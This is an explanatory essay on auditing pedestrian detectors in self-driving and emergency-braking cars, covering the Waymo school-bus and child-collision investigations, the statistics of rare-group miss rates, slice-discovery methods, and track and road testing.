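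A simpler safeguard is to have the car wait. A wrong "No" sends the car past children who are boarding, which is much worse than the short delay and irritation a wrong "Yes" causes for drivers behind. A car that has stopped for what may be a loading bus should therefore go only when there is strong evidence that it isn't one.

Remote answers could also do lasting damage if a company reused them as training labels. A bus with its stop arms out, labelled "No", would become a negative example of what the model needs to recognise. Nothing published shows that Waymo does this, but any developer planning to train on remote answers would have to check them first.

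The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this incident and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It has not explained why the software was uncertain, what the worker could see or why the worker answered as they did. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. So far, no official finding attributes any of the school-bus incidents to missing examples.

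### A recall that may not have worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents.

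The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 50 weeks, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had dropped from 2.2 to 0.6. The real counts are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

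Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If that is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence that something changed, because at one citation a week Waymo would have received about 20 during the school weeks between the end of March and early November.

It is much weaker evidence about what changed. Waymo may have trained on the Austin recordings, altered the planner again, changed what its remote workers see or kept its cars away from buses. Koopman had suggested avoiding buses by using the apps that track them, which would cut citations without improving recognition. Citations also depend on someone recording the offence. Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, but reports from Atlanta relied on witnesses, so incidents in a city without cameras could have gone unticketed.

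Waymo could test whether the extra examples helped by training the same software with and without the Austin data, then replaying recorded encounters with stopped buses through both versions. It would need to keep the test encounters out of both training sets, and preferably use ones from other cities. Waymo may well have run such a comparison already, but it has published none.

### The child in Santa Monica

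On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Oltorf Street incident, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. This collision looks at first like better evidence of a recognition gap, because detectors in published tests miss children more often than adults. The girl had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph in the opposite lane, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

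Any driver would find it hard to avoid a child who steps out from between two cars, so the collision alone can't show that the software was slow to recognise her. Shepardson reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and had slowed to under 6 mph when it touched her. This is the company's account, but the NTSB confirms from the video that the car braked before impact.

Speed may matter more here than recognition. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², the car would need about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and another half metre to stop. From 15 mph, it would need only 3.2 metres to stop, so by this rough calculation it would have stopped just short of her if it had braked from the same point. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA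 asks whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles around.

The car could also have been slow to recognise the girl. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect and classify children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply includes only the questions, not the answers. The car's own recordings should show when she first came into view of any sensor and when the software began to track her. A long interval between the two would suggest slow recognition, while a very short one would make the car's speed the main question.

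## Audits that look for failing groups in existing data

Waymo learned of its school-bus failures from what its cars did on public roads. Developers would rather find such failures in recordings they already have, before putting anyone at risk. If they can name the group they are worried about, they can label its members and count how many the detector misses. This is still the most dependable audit, although it requires labelling many people. Other methods search for failing groups without anyone naming them first. These can suggest groups nobody had thought of, but in tests they missed many of the failures that researchers had planted.

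### Counting misses in a named group

An audit of a named group needs a label for each person or image, and sometimes nobody can supply one. When Li and colleagues sorted 5,933 street images by weather, two annotators and an arbitrator could not tell whether 1,856 of them showed rain.

The audit also needs enough people. If a detector misses a share $m$ of the $n$ people in a group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

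$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The detectors in that study missed an average of 63% of children at night, in images containing about 71 children. For a single detector with that miss rate, the margin of error is about 11 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 74%. That is precise enough to show that the detector is bad at finding children at night, but not to rank it against another detector that missed 55% of a different set of 71 children. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would require images of more than 2,200 children.

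Testing more detectors on the same children doesn't make up for the small sample, and the real margin of error is wider if one child appears in several frames.

A perfect score on a small group is weak evidence too. If the true miss rate is $m$, a detector finds all $n$ people with probability $(1-m)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

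$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that found all 71 children could therefore still have a miss rate of about 4%. It would have to find 300 children in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

At the other extreme, with as many pedestrians as Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, even a 0.4-point gap between those with their legs together and the rest would be statistically significant.

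### Crossed groups and empty cells

The people most at risk may belong to several scarce groups at once, such as a child who uses a wheelchair and is out at night. The table starts from the people Li's team labelled and assumes that wheelchair users are as common among them as among the people in nuScenes, where they account for about 0.24% of the boxes.

| Group | People in the test data | Miss rate that a perfect score could not rule out |
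|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 0.015% |
| Children | 591 | 0.5% |
| Children at night | About 71 | 4% |
| Children in wheelchairs at night | 0.17 expected | Any |

On these assumptions, about one person in 119,000 is a child in a wheelchair at night. A dataset would need roughly 36 million labelled people to include 300 of them.

Crossing attributes also multiplies the number of comparisons. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. Even if the detector worked equally well for every combination, and each had enough people to test, about 51 would look like failures at the usual 5% significance level.

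In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how often audits of language models report failing groups that aren't real. They shuffled the record of which answers were wrong, so that no group of questions was really harder than the rest, and then searched for failing groups. On a benchmark with 41 candidate groups, their method, JANUS, reported at least one group in 23.0% of the shuffles. Requiring the group's higher error rate to reappear in examples set aside for checking cut this to 8.5%. With the same check, a standard statistical correction for multiple tests reported a group in 1.4% of the shuffles.

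Strict checks also reject real gaps. In simulations with between 115 and 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed gaps 80% of the time only when they were about 36 to 47 points. These were favorable conditions, because each group contained half of the examples. In one real audit, Repantis and colleagues had to drop a property that was true of 141 out of 150 questions, because the other nine were too few for a comparison. Most of the groups that matter for pedestrian detection split the data far more unevenly than that.

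### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery is an automated search for groups on which a model does badly. It requires the correct answer for each image to identify the model's errors, but it doesn't require group labels.

In the classic audit, software first embeds each image, turning it into a list of numbers such that similar images get similar lists. It then looks for clusters of images on which the model often fails. Finally, a person or another program describes what the images in each cluster have in common.

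d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, took the embedding from the last hidden layer of the model under test. Their method moves a "spotlight" around this space until it covers the region with the highest average loss:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S, \qquad k_i = \max\!\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\ 0\big)$$

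Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $\ell_i$ is its loss. The spotlight is centred at $\mu$, and a larger $\tau$ makes it narrower. The minimum size $S$ keeps it from shrinking to the single image with the highest loss. On a model that guessed people's gender from their faces, one spotlight picked out mostly young children and another picked out faces in profile, although the method had no labels for age or camera angle.

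The minimum spotlight size limits what the method can find. d'Eon and colleagues set it at 2% of the images for vision models, because the images in smaller spotlights had no visible theme. In a test set the size of Li's, that is about 400 people, so the 71 children at night would make up less than a fifth of even the smallest spotlight that contained them all.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that places matching pictures and phrases close together. This lets the software describe a cluster of pictures in words. It averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average for the whole class and finds the phrase nearest to the result. If the cluster consists of missed pedestrians holding umbrellas, subtracting the average for "person" should leave something close to "umbrella".

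### How many planted failures these methods find

To measure how well slice discovery works, researchers need models whose failures they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some tests, they made one kind of image scarce in training, at between 1% and 10% of its class. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Domino also suggests phrases to describe the groups, and for about 35% of the scarce groups in photographs, its top phrase was the group's name or a synonym. The researchers warn that such tools could give people "a false sense of security".

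Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, also counted false reports. They drew simple images of coloured shapes and deliberately mislabelled certain combinations in training, so they knew everything the model would get wrong. They planted failures the same way in models trained on COCO photographs. Their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the model's internal representation to two dimensions before looking for clusters.

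| Method | Planted failures found, drawn shapes | False reports, drawn shapes | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The drop in performance from shapes to photographs is even worse than it looks, because the researchers required a method to cover only half of a planted group in photographs, compared with 80% for shapes.

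The low rates of false reports are less reassuring than they seem, because they leave out the models on which a method found nothing. Plumb and colleagues also could not calculate a rate for models trained on photographs. These models have natural failures that nobody has catalogued, so a report that matches no planted failure may still be correct.

All four methods did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged two failures into one. Most also did worse on narrowly defined groups. These results are discouraging for pedestrian detectors, which probably have many failures, some very narrow. It is unclear how far the results generalize, though, because a model that learned from wrong labels may fail differently from one that lacked examples.

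### What people conclude from the output

A cluster is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer-science students could do this. Each student looked at sets of pictures in which a network had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis, and described the kind of picture that seemed to cause the failures. The researchers then collected more pictures that fitted the description, and counted it as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general.

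The researchers found enough matching pictures to check 136 descriptions. The students were right 73% of the time with clusters from Domino, 49% with clusters from PlaneSpot and 35% with a random selection of the network's errors. Only Domino's lead over the random selection was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted failures in photographs than Domino, so the tool that does best on that kind of benchmark may not be the one that helps people most.

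Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a cluster were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters.

This makes sense given how the software selects pictures. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people with umbrellas and 10% of people without them. Among 1,000 people with umbrellas, it misses 100, and a cluster might show 20 of those. Anyone looking at the cluster would blame the umbrellas, because it doesn't show the 900 the detector found.

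The students also interpreted the same clusters differently. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. Johnson and colleagues recommend that users check their conclusions, which in practice still means testing the model on a named group. The researchers' own checks were rough, and some used as few as 15 pictures. With that few, the margin of error can reach 25 points, more than the 20-point gap they were looking for.

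### Vision-language models as labellers

Most of these methods were designed for models that give one answer per image. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for object detectors, argues that they suit detection poorly because the object and its surroundings both matter. For example, if a detector misses one of seven people in a street scene, a method that marks the whole image as a failure does not distinguish the missed person from the other six.

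Newer methods use models that handle both pictures and text to describe each object individually. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of attributes that safety experts consider relevant, such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP labels each person, and a search program looks for combinations of labels with high error rates. The results are easy to act on, but the method depends on the list including the right attributes.

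CLIP's labels are less reliable for pedestrians than for portraits, because people in the street are often far away, badly lit or partly hidden. Wrong labels dilute a gap. Suppose that only half of the people CLIP labels as wheelchair users really are, and that the detector misses 60% of wheelchair users and 10% of everyone else. The miss rate in the labelled group will be 35%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with a formula equivalent to

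$$m_S = \frac{b\,m_C - (1-a)\,m_{\bar C}}{a+b-1}$$

where $m_S$ is the true miss rate for the group, and $m_C$ and $m_{\bar C}$ are the miss rates for people with and without the label. The share of labelled people who belong to the group is $a$, and the share of unlabelled people who don't belong to it is $b$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b$ close to 1, the formula recovers the 60%.

Testers need a human-labelled sample to estimate $a$ and $b$. The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which the researchers found isn't always true. For example, both may make mistakes on a wheelchair user in deep shadow.

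*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) lets a GPT model choose the attributes as well, then checks every combination of up to three or four attributes that has at least ten examples. On cars and pedestrians from KITTI, it flagged groups whose average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. It found 4,808 such groups for the detector YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, the fewest of the four detectors.

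Nobody can investigate 4,808 groups one by one, and many must overlap. Some probably appear to fail only by chance. If a detector misses 20% of people overall, it will miss four or more people in an ordinary group of ten about 12% of the time, which looks like a gap of at least 20 points. In groups of 100, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels seldom change a group's average. That is true of large groups, but three wrong labels in a group of ten could easily create an apparent failure or hide a real one.

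Still, HiBug2 does find real weaknesses. Fine-tuning a detector on 500 extra images from the groups HiBug2 had flagged raised the detector's score from 0.651 to 0.683, while 500 random images raised it to 0.655. In a separate test on software that locates people's joints, the common failures included people lying down, which shows that the method can find that group when the data contain it.

### A benchmark for detectors

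The most direct test of slice discovery on object detectors comes from *GH-ESD*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple. The team ran four detectors on more than 12,000 images, and three experts sorted the errors into 21 kinds of failure, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the experts' descriptions and correcting the bounding boxes, both for these failures and for a similar set in image segmentation.

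The team's own method uses a language model to suggest what is likely to be difficult and adds patterns from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each suspected failure, and the method keeps only those failures for which the error rate rises with the score. It returned 102 groups, of which 74% corresponded to a known failure, and together they covered 90% of the known failures. On the same images, HiBug2 returned 3,666 groups, of which 36% corresponded to a known failure, and together they covered 71% of the known failures.

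That comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each reported group matched a known failure, but it had also helped write the new method's hypotheses. A fairer comparison uses the human annotations to check the ten objects that each method ranked highest for each known failure. On average, 73% of the new method's objects belonged to the failure, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for an older clustering method adapted to detectors.

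False alarms would also be more common in practice. The team replaced the detectors' outputs with correct answers for every object outside the experts' groups, which removed stray errors that could have misled the search.

Most of the method's success came from the language model's general knowledge. The 73% fell to 62% when suspicions came only from that knowledge, and to 21% when they came only from patterns in the images. The software largely named plausible groups in advance, much as a human expert would, and then tested them. This is useful because a language model can propose hundreds of groups in minutes, but it is least likely to help with a failure that nobody has written about, such as the one Treviranus predicted for a friend who pushes his wheelchair backwards.

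### When models disagree

A developer with a large archive can run two person detectors on it and look at the detections that only one of them makes. This requires no labels or list of groups, but a human has to review each disagreement, because the second detector may have found someone the first one missed or may have mistaken a lamp post for a person.

A second detector helps most if it misses different people from the first. If two detectors each miss 30 of 100 wheelchair users and their misses are unrelated, they will share about 9 misses, and the second will reveal about 21 of the first one's 30. If they share 24 misses, the second will reveal only 6.

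The available evidence suggests that detectors often do poorly on the same groups. When the HiBug2 team ranked groups by average IoU, the worst tenth overlapped by an average of 86% among the four detectors. For three image classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. Chen and colleagues think the detectors share failures because some objects are inherently hard to detect, such as small or hidden ones. However, two detectors can do poorly on the same group but miss different people in it, and comparing them would then reveal many of the misses. The team didn't report how often the detectors missed the same person.

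Comparing models should reveal more failures when the models differ more, whether developers train them to disagree or start from different pre-trained networks. Comparing a model with a different kind of sensor may work even better. If lidar detects something solid where the camera detector reports an empty road, the recording is worth reviewing even if every camera model agrees that the road is empty.

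### Inputs that look unfamiliar

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores how far each input lies from the training data, much as Jiang and colleagues do in their search for rare objects. Developers can use these scores to audit a model as well as to collect training data.

Searching for rare inputs produces many false alarms. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has an unusual posture, and that the detector flags 90% of these people and 1% of everyone else. In an archive of a million people, it will flag about 90 people with unusual postures and 10,000 others. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, but reviewing about 10,000 people takes much less work than reviewing a million.

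Correctly flagging an input as unfamiliar doesn't establish that the model failed on it. A detector may easily find a wheelchair user who looks unfamiliar. It may also miss familiar-looking people, such as those with straight elbows in the posture study, and an audit that looked only for unfamiliar inputs would overlook those failures.

The most dangerous case is a person whom every model confidently classifies as background. A detector that has learned to ignore people lying down may represent such a person much as it represents a kerb or a patch of tarmac, which appear many thousands of times in its training data, so the unfamiliarity score is low. If the other models learned the same thing, their predictions match and none shows high uncertainty. A human labelling the image would still catch the error.

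### Groups that the data do not contain

None of these audits can find a failure on a group that is absent from the audit data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery is limited by the coverage of the dataset it searches, and *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing methods. Better software doesn't help, because without examples from the group there are no errors to cluster and no inputs on which two models could disagree.

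An audit can also miss a group that appears in the images, because the annotators drew no boxes around its members or the testers excluded short boxes. Running several models on the unlabelled images could still reveal a man lying in the road, if at least one model marks him as a person.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict further failures beyond their data. Their software takes a group on which the model does badly and swaps one attribute for a similar one, so a failure on people sitting down might suggest a failure on people lying down. YOLOv8 did 64.6% worse on the groups predicted this way than it did overall, so the predictions were often good. However, the researchers could measure this only because they had images of those groups. Software can suggest "child lying in the road at night" without having seen an example, but someone has to find or create images of such children before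 anyone can count how often a detector misses them.

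## Audits that create or seek out rare cases

If no recording shows a child in a wheelchair on a dark street, testers can create the scene with a graphics engine or an image generator, or pull a dummy across a closed track. They can also search for rare cases by driving millions of miles or asking wheelchair users what the developers have overlooked. These audits can cover groups missing from existing datasets, but the best-documented failures they have found were in cars already on sale.

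### One change to a simulated street

A simulator lets testers render a street with someone walking, then render it again with a wheelchair user in the same place, under the same light and at the same speed. Using each scene twice makes the comparison more precise, because a confusing background affects both pictures. If the detector finds only the walker in $b$ of $n$ scenes and only the wheelchair user in $c$ of them, the gap and its standard error are

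$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose a detector finds the walker in 900 of 1,000 scenes and the wheelchair user in 840, with $b = 80$ and $c = 20$. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 scenes each would give a margin of 2.9 points.

It is hard to change only one thing in a test image. A seated person is shorter than a standing one, so testers comparing a wheelchair user with a walker also need a version in which the walker appears just as short. Generated images are harder to control, because a model that adds a wheelchair to a photograph may also alter the shadows or blur the person's outline. Testers can check for this by having the same model redraw the original walker. If the detector misses the redrawn walker too, the editing is probably the cause.

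Large numbers of rendered scenes can also mislead. If a detector finds thousands of rendered wheelchair users without a miss, but they all use the same three wheelchairs, the result is weak evidence that it would find someone using a different wheelchair.

There is some evidence that failures found in simulation recur with real images. In the Carla simulator, Pathiraja and colleagues found a gap for children but not for skin tone. Li and colleagues' revised results from real street images show the same pattern, though the detectors were different. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) also reported that findings from *3DB*, a tool for testing image models on rendered objects, carried over to the physical world. Their test used ordinary objects, which are easier to render convincingly than people.

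A proper test would list the groups on which the model fails in simulation, film real people from those groups and count how many of the failures recur. It should also include groups on which the model passed, since a simulator that misses real failures is more dangerous than one that produces a few false ones.

Simulation is well suited to finding gaps before deployment because it puts nobody at risk. Developers presumably find and fix many this way without publishing them. The public examples are less impressive, because Pathiraja and colleagues tested a research detector that was not in use in any car, and Uber's published simulation of the Tempe crash came after the crash.

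### Reflective strips on black clothing

Track tests use real cars and sensors, so their results don't depend on how realistic an image looks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, used one to study clothing that is supposed to make pedestrians safer. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three ordinary 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The cars had automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop the car if the driver doesn't react.

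The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips imitate a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit with no road lighting, at 10 lux, and at 20 lux, the level US highway authorities recommend at crosswalks. The dummy crossed from both sides, and they ran each combination up to three times.

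The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of its 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of its 53. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
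|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest comparison comes from the Mazda at 20 lux, which slowed by 84% for a dummy in black but did not slow at all when the same dummy wore reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole human shape, but they don't know. Without access to the software, nobody outside the companies can tell whether missing training examples were the cause.

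Each figure in the table comes from at most six runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Chance probably explains why the Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. It is less likely to explain the results for the strips, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them in any lighting, from either side of the road.

The Honda had already earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's own night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy. All three models had been on sale for more than a year when the study appeared, so this audit found the gap after deployment.

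Road workers' clothing usually has its reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. Kidd and Spivey left open whether this fabric would avoid the problem, and a later test suggests that it doesn't always. For *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA dressed an adult dummy in full high-visibility workwear and tested four 2024 and 2025 car models at 25 mph. By day, the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time. At night, the effect of the workwear ranged from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection".

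Vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 US roadside assistance workers a year between 2020 and 2024, according to *AAA*, AASHTO Journal's report on the retest.

### A child between two parked cars

AAA had run a broader set of tests six years earlier, on 2019 versions of the same four models: the Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. In one test in AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars. The test cars hit it 89% of the time at 20 mph, and none avoided it at 30 mph. Each car made five runs, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), so the 89% comes from about 20 runs.

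The cars did better with an adult crossing in daylight at 20 mph than with the child, hitting the adult dummy 60% of the time. But the child came out from between parked cars and the adult did not, so the result doesn't show that the cars were worse at recognising children. To separate the effect of the parked cars from that of the type of dummy, testers would have to send an adult dummy out from between the same cars, or have the child dummy cross in the open.

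The 2019 cars also failed in common situations. They were ineffective at night, and none slowed for an adult crossing just after the car turned right. By the 2025 retest, night-time avoidance at 25 mph had risen from 0% to 60%. The retest used only an adult dummy, so it does not show whether the cars have improved as much for children.

### Two dummies for everyone on foot

Carmakers pay closest attention to the tests that decide whether they can sell a car and how many safety stars it gets. Euro NCAP, a consumer testing programme whose requirements go well beyond the law, awards the stars in Europe. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines two pedestrian dummies, an adult and a child, both with moving limbs.

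| Dummy | Movement | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Walks across from the near side at 5 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult | Runs across from the far side at 8 km/h | Day and night |
| Child | Runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult | Walks along the road ahead of the car at 5 km/h | Day, and night without street lights |
| Adult | Walks across a junction as the car turns | Day |

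The protocol has no dummy in a wheelchair or with a walker or cane, and none sitting, crouching or lying down. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses the same two pedestrian dummies.

The tests are demanding within these limits. In the daylight test with the child, the manufacturer predicts the car's performance for 18 combinations of six speeds and three points of impact. The laboratory then checks five of them at random, so tuning the car for a few known test points won't work.

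Euro NCAP added a robustness check in 2026 because it had seen high-scoring cars do badly after small changes to a test. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes trials with four vehicles. Testers added traffic cones, parked cars and other clutter to the scene. They also dressed the pedestrian dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, stopped its legs from moving and had it jog on the spot. Some cars that had scored highly in the original test braked far less after minor changes.

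Little of the work on clothing and posture reached the official track tests. Euro NCAP's 2026 rating includes "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard scenarios. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) allows laboratories to add lamp posts, bins, bollards, parked bicycles, a second pedestrian or the glare of oncoming headlights. Laboratories can also change the dummy's speed and starting point. The document lists no changes to the dummy's body or clothes.

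Manufacturers can earn points for recognizing pedestrians of unusual types or appearance by submitting their own evidence, which laboratories don't check on the track. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) calls for at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds showing that the system classified the person. It also has fields for detection rates, but it sets no minimum rate and lets companies withhold sensitive figures. Three successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% even if the company picked the clips at random, and companies have an incentive to pick clips in which the system succeeded.

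The protocol doesn't specify which types of pedestrian count as unusual. An earlier draft that Palao and colleagues reproduce lists only "child" as the alternative to an adult. A manufacturer could presumably submit clips of wheelchair users, but it isn't required to. It would also gain little by doing so, because under the protocol's scoring formula, evidence about appearance and evidence about type are each worth about 0.11 of the 10 points available for pedestrians.

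NHTSA's *Final Rule Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Light Vehicles*, which has not yet taken effect, will require new cars and light trucks in the US to brake automatically for pedestrians. The systems must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The tests use child and adult mannequins. Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) reports that the rule doesn't specifically include people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, despite many comments from advocates. NHTSA has said it wants to explore additional test dummies.

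Manufacturers were to comply by September 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. A road-safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Official tests can prevent failures before a car goes on sale, because manufacturers know the test conditions in advance and design for them. This probably helped improve braking at night. IIHS says carmakers are working on it in response to its ratings, and the cars AAA tested got much better at it. Official tests leave out wheelchair users, so a company can get top marks without knowing whether its cars stop for them. Adding a dummy in a wheelchair would probably lead to a similar improvement at modest cost.

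### How many miles without a death

Road testing doesn't require anyone to think of the rare case in advance, because the streets supply it eventually. The difficulty is how long that takes. If deaths happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no worse than $\lambda$, the developers need enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%:

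$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance.

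If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, a pace at which it would drive the first of these distances, 275 million miles, in two years and eight months. But the cars are carrying paying passengers on public streets for most of those miles, so the proof arrives long after deployment. The miles also come from many versions of the software, which limits what they can prove about the current one, as in the school-bus case.

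A fleet can also have a good overall death rate but a bad one for a small group. Suppose one in 500 people killed on the road is a wheelchair user. To show that it kills wheelchair users no more often than human drivers do, a fleet would have to drive about 137 billion miles without killing one, 500 times the distance needed for road deaths overall. No company will drive that far before launch, so the evidence about wheelchair users has to come from tests that deliberately include them.

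Developers can learn faster by counting near misses and late braking, which are far more common than deaths. But if the software never detected the person, the car's own records are a poor source for these events, and someone has to review the video or compare the camera's output with the lidar's to discover the near miss.

### Estimating what nobody has met yet

Even a fleet that can't prove its safety can estimate how much it has yet to see. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose observers sort $N$ events into kinds, and $n_1$ of those kinds have turned up exactly once. The probability that the next event is of an entirely new kind is approximately

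$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

A kind of event that has probability $p$ occurs exactly once in $N$ events with probability $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$. The probability that it is absent from the first $N$ events and then occurs next is $p(1-p)^N$. For a rare kind, the first probability is almost exactly $N$ times the second. Summing over all kinds gives the formula.

The fifty rare postures from the discussion of missing examples can be used to check an estimate based on cases that appear only once. One person in 10,000 adopts each posture, and the dataset has 20,000 people. About 13.5 of the postures should appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next person has a new posture is 13.5/20,000, or 0.068%. About 6.8 postures should be missing, and together they account for 0.068% of people, which matches the estimate. The developers could have made the estimate without knowing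 how many postures exist. But because so few postures appear exactly once, the estimate could easily be off by half by chance.

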